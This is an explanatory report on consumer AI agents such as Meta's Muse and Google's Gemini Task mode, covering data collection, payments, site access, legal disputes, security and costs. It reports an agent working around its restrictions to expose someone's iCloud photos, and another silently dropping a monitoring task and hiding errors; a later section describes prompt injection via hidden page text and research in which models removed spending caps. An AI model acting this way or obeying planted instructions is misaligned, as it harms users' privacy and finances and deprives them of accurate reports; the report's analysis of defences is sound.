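Meta planned to release Muse in April but delayed it to improve security. When Muse came out, staff were still reporting very mixed results on internal forums, according to Paul of Reuters, who saw the posts. One employee found Muse so useful for arranging travel that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Another reported that an agent, asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, had worked around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Bosworth complained that he kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

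A third employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without mentioning them, and sometimes switched the monitoring off for no apparent reason. If tickets go on sale at an unknown moment in an eight-hour day, an agent that watches for only 15 minutes has about a 3 percent chance of catching the start of sales. The user would probably have stopped checking too, thinking Muse was still looking.

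These are anecdotes from people testing software before its release, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. But they show that not all the failures were failures of reasoning. Keeping a page open all day and staying logged in depend partly on ordinary engineering, which more demonstrations would not necessarily improve.

Outside reviewers disagreed as well. The Week's *Muse* (2026) presented it as a "genuinely impressive" digital helper. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* tested it by asking for a Domino's pizza, a restaurant reservation through Resy and a repeat Amazon order of toilet paper. Muse struggled with all three errands because each required so much time and access from the user. Three errands are a small sample, but they are the sort of thing consumer assistants are supposed to do. The honeymoon and pizza examples are less contradictory than they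 look, because planning three weeks in Indonesia takes so many hours that some supervision is worth it, while a regular customer can order a pizza in a couple of minutes.

Meta also did not entirely control which services its agent could use. Resy warns that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and a better model would not change that policy.

Muse was only six weeks old when CBS News described it as popular with consumers. Some of that early use may have come from curiosity, as with ChatGPT agent, and the free version makes Muse easy to try and abandon.

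### How Muse collects data

Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. This data includes several things the employee recordings lacked. Each conversation begins with a request, which makes the goal clear, followed by the actions Muse takes. The user may then give feedback by approving an email, rejecting a purchase or explaining that "Friday" meant next Friday. Users provide this data without pay.

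An approval is a weak judgement, though, if people give it by reflex. Suppose Muse proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong, and users approve all the right ones. Careful users who catch 45 of the wrong ones leave 5 errors among 955 approved actions, or 0.5 percent. Users who catch only 5 leave 45 errors among 995, or 4.5 percent, barely below the original error rate of 5 percent. Reflexive approvals would therefore be poor training data as well as a poor safeguard. Corrections are more informative because people rarely make them by reflex, as when they rewrite an email.

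Data from users also gives a biased sample of tasks. People stop asking an assistant for things it does badly, as they did with Siri, so Meta would get many examples of dinner plans and few of the tasks Muse failed at in its first week. Meta could fill the gaps by writing practice tasks, much as ByteDance had people demonstrate desktop tasks that the public datasets lacked.

Meta has not described how it turns Muse conversations into training data. "Interactions" could mean only the messages or also the actions in the browser, and it is unclear whether approvals count as labels. Human review has a precedent in Meta's chatbots. In August 2025, before Muse existed, contract workers told Business Insider that they read users' conversations to help improve Meta's AI. They said they saw more unredacted personal data in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients (Smith, 2025). An agent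 that reads email and books doctors' appointments would hold far more sensitive material than a chatbot.

Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the contents of a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. It also promised a version of Muse by the end of 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta could not read conversations in that version, so it presumably could not train on them either. Users can also tell Muse to forget something it has learned about them, but erasing the agent's memory doesn't remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

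Meta charges programmers much less for its coding product if they choose a "contributor tier", which lets Meta use their work to improve its models. Wang said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders chose it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The employees who protested against MCI had objected partly to having no choice, and one told the BBC that many technical staff were open to helping improve the models. A discount may therefore bring in useful recordings of work that an order from management did not, although programmers' work again includes few household errands.

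Data from product use can't explain how assistants first became good enough, because an agent collects little of it until people find the agent worth using. In 2015, Facebook tried to get around this by having people do M's work until the software could learn it. Muse started with a model that could already do some of the work, which makes the same plan far cheaper. If Meta succeeds, the data could help it improve Muse faster than a competitor with few users could improve its own agent, but Meta has not yet published anything that shows how much Muse has learned this way.

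## Gemini Task mode, and the need for access, payment and security

Resy can delete a diner's account for using an automated agent, and better training would not get Muse past that rule. Obstacles like this suggest another explanation for the long wait. Consumer agents may have needed permission to use other companies' sites, a safe way to pay and protection from attackers more than they needed better models and more data.

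Google is a good test case because it controls more of these things than most of its competitors. On 17 November 2026 it opened Task mode, the agent in its Gemini app, to free users in six countries. Besides a new model, Google had its own maps, email, calendar, password manager, browser and payment service.

### What Task mode does

Task mode began in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, and Google renamed it in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). The free version runs on the Gemini 4 Hydrogen model. Users start it by switching the app from Chat to Task.

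Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, announced the change in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) with examples from his own household. In one, he asked Gemini to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early Friday service for a 2019 Honda Odyssey. Gemini found the dealerships on Google Maps, phoned both at once, waited on hold, arranged an appointment and added it to his calendar. This took less than five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Gemini immediately told the dealerships that it was an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

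Woodward also had a surprise electricity bill of $389. Gemini went through earlier statements and traced the increase to a heat pump that switched on around 4 p.m., when electricity was most expensive. It also compared USB-C chargers for him, asked which wattage and colour he wanted, found a discount code worth $10 and paid through Google Pay.

These errands depended on outsiders to different degrees. The bill required only Woodward's own records, and the service appointment required a business that answers its phone. Only the charger required a way to pay and a shop that accepts agents.

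Google runs each account's tasks in a separate virtual machine and filters what the agent reads for hidden instructions. Gemini pauses for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", and users can set a hard spending cap. Sometimes Gemini leaves the final click to the user, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. Woodward admitted that Google had not eliminated all mistakes. Google does not seem to have published how often Gemini completes a task.

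Some of the limits have little to do with ability. Gemini can't call businesses for users in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska, although phone calls are no harder to make there than in other states. In July, Google extended Spark to its highest-paying subscribers worldwide, with support for local languages, but excluded the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). Regulation is the most likely reason in both cases.

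### What limited Duplex and Project Mariner

Google had demonstrated software making such calls eight years earlier, in May 2018, when Duplex phoned a hair salon and a restaurant in a convincingly human voice. After critics objected that the people answering could not tell they were talking to software, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

Duplex needed no connection to a restaurant's computer and usually no means of payment, so it avoided most of the obstacles in the rival explanation. But Google's engineers had to restrict it to a few narrow kinds of call, such as reserving a table, booking a haircut or asking about holiday opening hours. They trained it on anonymised phone conversations, and human operators supervised it while it learned each new kind. Like Facebook M, it needed new data for each kind of errand. In 2019 Google told The New York Times that people made about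 a quarter of the calls themselves and stepped in on about 15 percent of those the software began. Within those few kinds of call, the software therefore handled about $0.75 \times 0.85 = 64$ percent alone.

Project Mariner, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, was a browser agent built on Gemini 2.0. It scored 83.5 percent on WebVoyager, a test whose tasks OpenAI described as mostly simple. At first it worked slowly and only in the browser tab the user had open, so the user could not do anything else there while it ran. In May 2025 Google moved it to virtual machines that could run up to ten tasks at once, but offered it only on a plan costing $250 a month.

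Google also did not let the first version of Mariner enter card details or accept a site's terms for the user, probably because the company did not trust the model enough. Mariner did not need a special payment system to buy things, because a checkout form accepts a card number from anyone who types it.

A later Gemini feature could work inside food delivery and taxi apps, but it stopped before submitting the order so the user could check it. In techyes' *Gemini task automation uber doordash hands on*, a reviewer watched it take about nine minutes to order teriyaki. It struggled to find a side of greens that was at the top of the menu. The agent had access to the apps and the user handled the payment, but the model was still the weak point.

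### Amazon and the agents it turns away

Some online shops admit shopping agents and others block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Amazon, the most important shop that blocks them, asked Meta in September 2026 to remove Amazon.com from Muse and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

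Amazon's main legal dispute is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The user's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the assistant. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's requests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked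 by the Platform* (2026).

Both sides have a point. An agent with a customer's password is a security risk, particularly if it passes for a person. But an agent looking for the cheapest charger is also likely to ignore sponsored ones, and Amazon doesn't object to agents in general. It planned for its own Alexa+ to sign in to Thumbtack's website and arrange an oven repair.

On 9 March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order three weeks later and overturned it on 4 August. The law at issue punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges found that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according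 to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling gives agents less protection than it seems to. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon can still prohibit agents in its terms of service and block them technically. The decision also depended on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might decide differently if an agent contacted a shop directly. Muse, dots and much of Task mode browse from virtual machines in their makers' clouds, so the ruling may not cover the products that most consumers now use.

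An agent blocked by one site can often use another. In October, Amazon blocked a customer's Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company, and Musk suggested buying from another site, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026). This works for a phone charger, which many shops sell, but not for a restaurant that takes bookings only through Resy.

### Recording what the user authorised

The Chinese article about Grok Bot also describes a user who sent it a photograph of a credit card and received a plane ticket. Musk promised that SpaceX would cover any losses if the agent bought the wrong thing or leaked card details. An agent can evidently pay without a special payment system, but the card number then remains in its conversation, where a malicious web page might extract it.

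Stripe, a payments company, avoids this with Link, a digital wallet that can issue a card number for a single purchase. Stripe gives the example of an agent that watches for a free table at a popular restaurant and pays a deposit. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the procedure:

1. The agent sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase.
2. The user has 30 minutes to approve or decline it in Link's app or on its website.
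3. If the user approves, Link issues a one-time card number, which the agent enters at the checkout.

If the deposit is $40 and a $3 fee appears at checkout, the agent has to ask the user again. Neither the restaurant nor the agent receives the user's real card number. But the agent writes the description that the user approves, so if it reserves the wrong Friday and describes the booking as the right one, the user will approve a mistake. The 30-minute limit is also awkward when an agent finds a table while its user is asleep. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill says Stripe plans to let people decide when an agent can spend without asking.

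Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, already provides for this, and Task mode uses it for purchases. Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. AP2 records permission in mandates, which are digitally signed so that any later change can be detected. A Checkout Mandate goes to the shop and covers the items, while a Payment Mandate authorises the payment.

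Each mandate has an open and a closed form. For Woodward's charger, an open Checkout Mandate might allow any white 65-watt charger under $40, so the agent could buy one while he was busy. A closed one would name a particular charger and its final price. The closed form protects the user more because it refers to the purchase agreed with the shop. With the open form, the user must have thought of every condition that matters.

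AP2's specification leaves the agent's developer to work out what the user wants. A signature can prove that the user approved "dinner for four on Friday, deposit up to $40", but not that the user would have accepted a table at 20:30. AP2 therefore helps to settle who is responsible for a mistake, but preventing the mistake still depends largely on the model.

It can even be hard to establish who is responsible for an unwanted purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a permission to make purchases that the user granted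 weeks earlier and that was still active. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents to keep records of their actions, but would not expressly require records that connect all three companies.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

OpenAI had a separate model monitor Operator's screens for prompt injections, which are instructions planted to mislead an agent. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes how the instructions can arrive in a support ticket, a document or the results of a database query. A restaurant's page could include a line in white text on a white background telling the agent that, to complete the booking, it must forward the customer's last ten emails to a given address.

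This can work because the model receives the user's request and the restaurant's page as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority, but the model has to infer which text deserves it. Ordinary booking software doesn't have this problem because it stores the customer's name as data and never treats it as a command.

Published success rates for such attacks vary widely with the model, its defences and the attacker's persistence. The open model that Kang and colleagues trained to avoid hazards still failed to avoid about a third of them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed the user's policies and removed spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

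Even a low success rate can make an attack worthwhile, because one planted instruction reaches every agent that opens the page. If $N$ agents read it and each follows it with probability $\varepsilon$, the attacker can expect $N\varepsilon$ victims. At a rate of 0.5 percent, a page that 20,000 agents visit would yield 100 victims. The company that runs the agent therefore faces a steady stream of incidents, even though the risk to each shopper is small on most days.

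Training can lower $\varepsilon$, and developers also try to limit what a deceived model can do. A spending cap stops an attack only if the agent can't change it. AP2 requires ordinary code, never a model, to check mandates, and a Link card can't simply be charged more than the user approved. Google's virtual machines keep one user's agent away from another user's data. They offer less protection against the restaurant's hidden line, because the agent needs access to its user's email. For that protection, users depend on Google's filters and on confirmations, as they did with Operator, or on a second agent like Muse's Sentinel.

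Google doesn't rely completely on these measures. Its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, which uses the earlier name, advises people to avoid tasks they find sensitive. It also warns that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

### What a long errand costs

An agent has to read its earlier steps again before each new one, so the cost of an errand rises faster than its length. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up $c$ tokens and each step adds $d$ more, the model reads

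$$nc + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ steps. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and 1,500 for each screenshot and action, an errand of 50 steps comes to about 2.1 million tokens, although the final record is only about 80,000 tokens long. Doubling the errand to 100 steps nearly quadruples the total, to about 7.9 million.

At Claude Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, the 50-step errand would cost about $10. Developers can reduce this by storing the model's work on text it has already read, which Anthropic charges at about a tenth of the normal price. The errand would then cost about $1.40, excluding the model's output. One errand a day would cost about $42 a month, about twice the price of a typical $20 subscription. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol does harder everyday tasks for a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs. A similar reduction here would bring the monthly cost down to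 about $6.

These are list prices for developers, and Google's own costs are probably lower. Even so, a free agent that ran one 20-cent errand a week for 100 million people would cost about $1 billion a year. When Google announced Task mode in October, it mentioned only paying subscribers, whose cheapest plan cost $19.99 a month, according to Rijo. The free version followed five weeks later on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A cheaper model probably made that possible, but Google has not published the cost of a task and may be willing to lose money on each one to keep people using its products.

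### The rival argument, premise by premise

The argument that consumer agents mainly waited for these arrangements needs three premises:

1. Ordinary people won't keep using an agent unless it can get into the sites they need, pay safely and resist attacks, at a price they accept.
2. Companies put the necessary arrangements in place only in 2025 and 2026.
3. Earlier agents could have completed everyday errands if those arrangements had existed.

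An agent that shops needs access to websites, a way to pay, and security, but only some errands require all three. Gemini explained Woodward's electricity bill without a payment system or a website's consent. People also tolerate weak security when an agent is useful enough. OpenClaw, for example, spread among skilled users despite malicious add-ons and a serious security flaw.

The dates fit this explanation less well. Alexa had stored payment details and more than 100,000 skills by 2019, and OpenTable and Expedia connected their services to ChatGPT in March 2023. Other arrangements came later, but some of them followed agents that already worked. Hill offers Link's wallet as a way for agents such as OpenClaw to make purchases, so Stripe launched it after OpenClaw had attracted users. Amazon sued Perplexity once Comet could shop on Amazon's site. Companies have little reason to build a payment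 system for agents that can't reach the checkout, or to sue their makers. AP2 is a partial exception, since Google announced it two months before OpenClaw began. According to its documentation, payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy", and browser agents such as Operator had already made this a practical problem.

The claim that earlier agents were good enough is the weakest of the three. WebArena's shop never blocked an agent, charged a real card or contained an attacker's instructions, yet the best GPT-4 agent completed only 14 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Every company that built a ChatGPT plugin had agreed to let ChatGPT use its service. Duplex could phone any restaurant, but needed people for about a third of its calls.

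Facebook M comes closest to the opposite case, because human trainers did what the software couldn't. In 2015 they bought tickets and booked flights without AP2, one-time cards or any law about agents. M did fail to call an Uber, perhaps because it had no connection to the service, but Facebook closed M without having automated the trainers' work.

It is harder to find a capable agent that failed because it lacked access, payment or security. The Doubao phone assistant lost access to WeChat and banking apps within days, but ByteDance has not published how well it worked before that. Comet remained available throughout its lawsuit. Security delayed Meta's release of Muse from April to September, and price kept dots from most ChatGPT subscribers for about two months. These delays added only months to a wait that had begun in 2015.

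A simple model shows why the balance has changed. If the agent can get into the site and pay in a share $a$ of errands, and completes each of those with probability $p$, it completes a share $ap$ of all errands. The values of $p$ below are close to GPT-4's score on WebArena and recent models' scores on LifeVal, but the 70 percent for $a$ is only a guess.

| | Errands completed | With access everywhere | With a better model |
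|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: $a = 0.7$, $p = 0.14$ | 10% | 14% | 56%, if $p$ rises to 0.8 |
| 2026: $a = 0.7$, $p = 0.8$ | 56% | 80% | 67%, if $p$ rises to 0.95 |

In 2023, opening every site to agents would have made little difference, because the agents failed at most errands anyway. By late 2026, on these assumptions, opening every site would help more than removing three-quarters of the model's remaining failures. Sites also have more reason to refuse agents that can shop successfully, so better models could make access harder to get.
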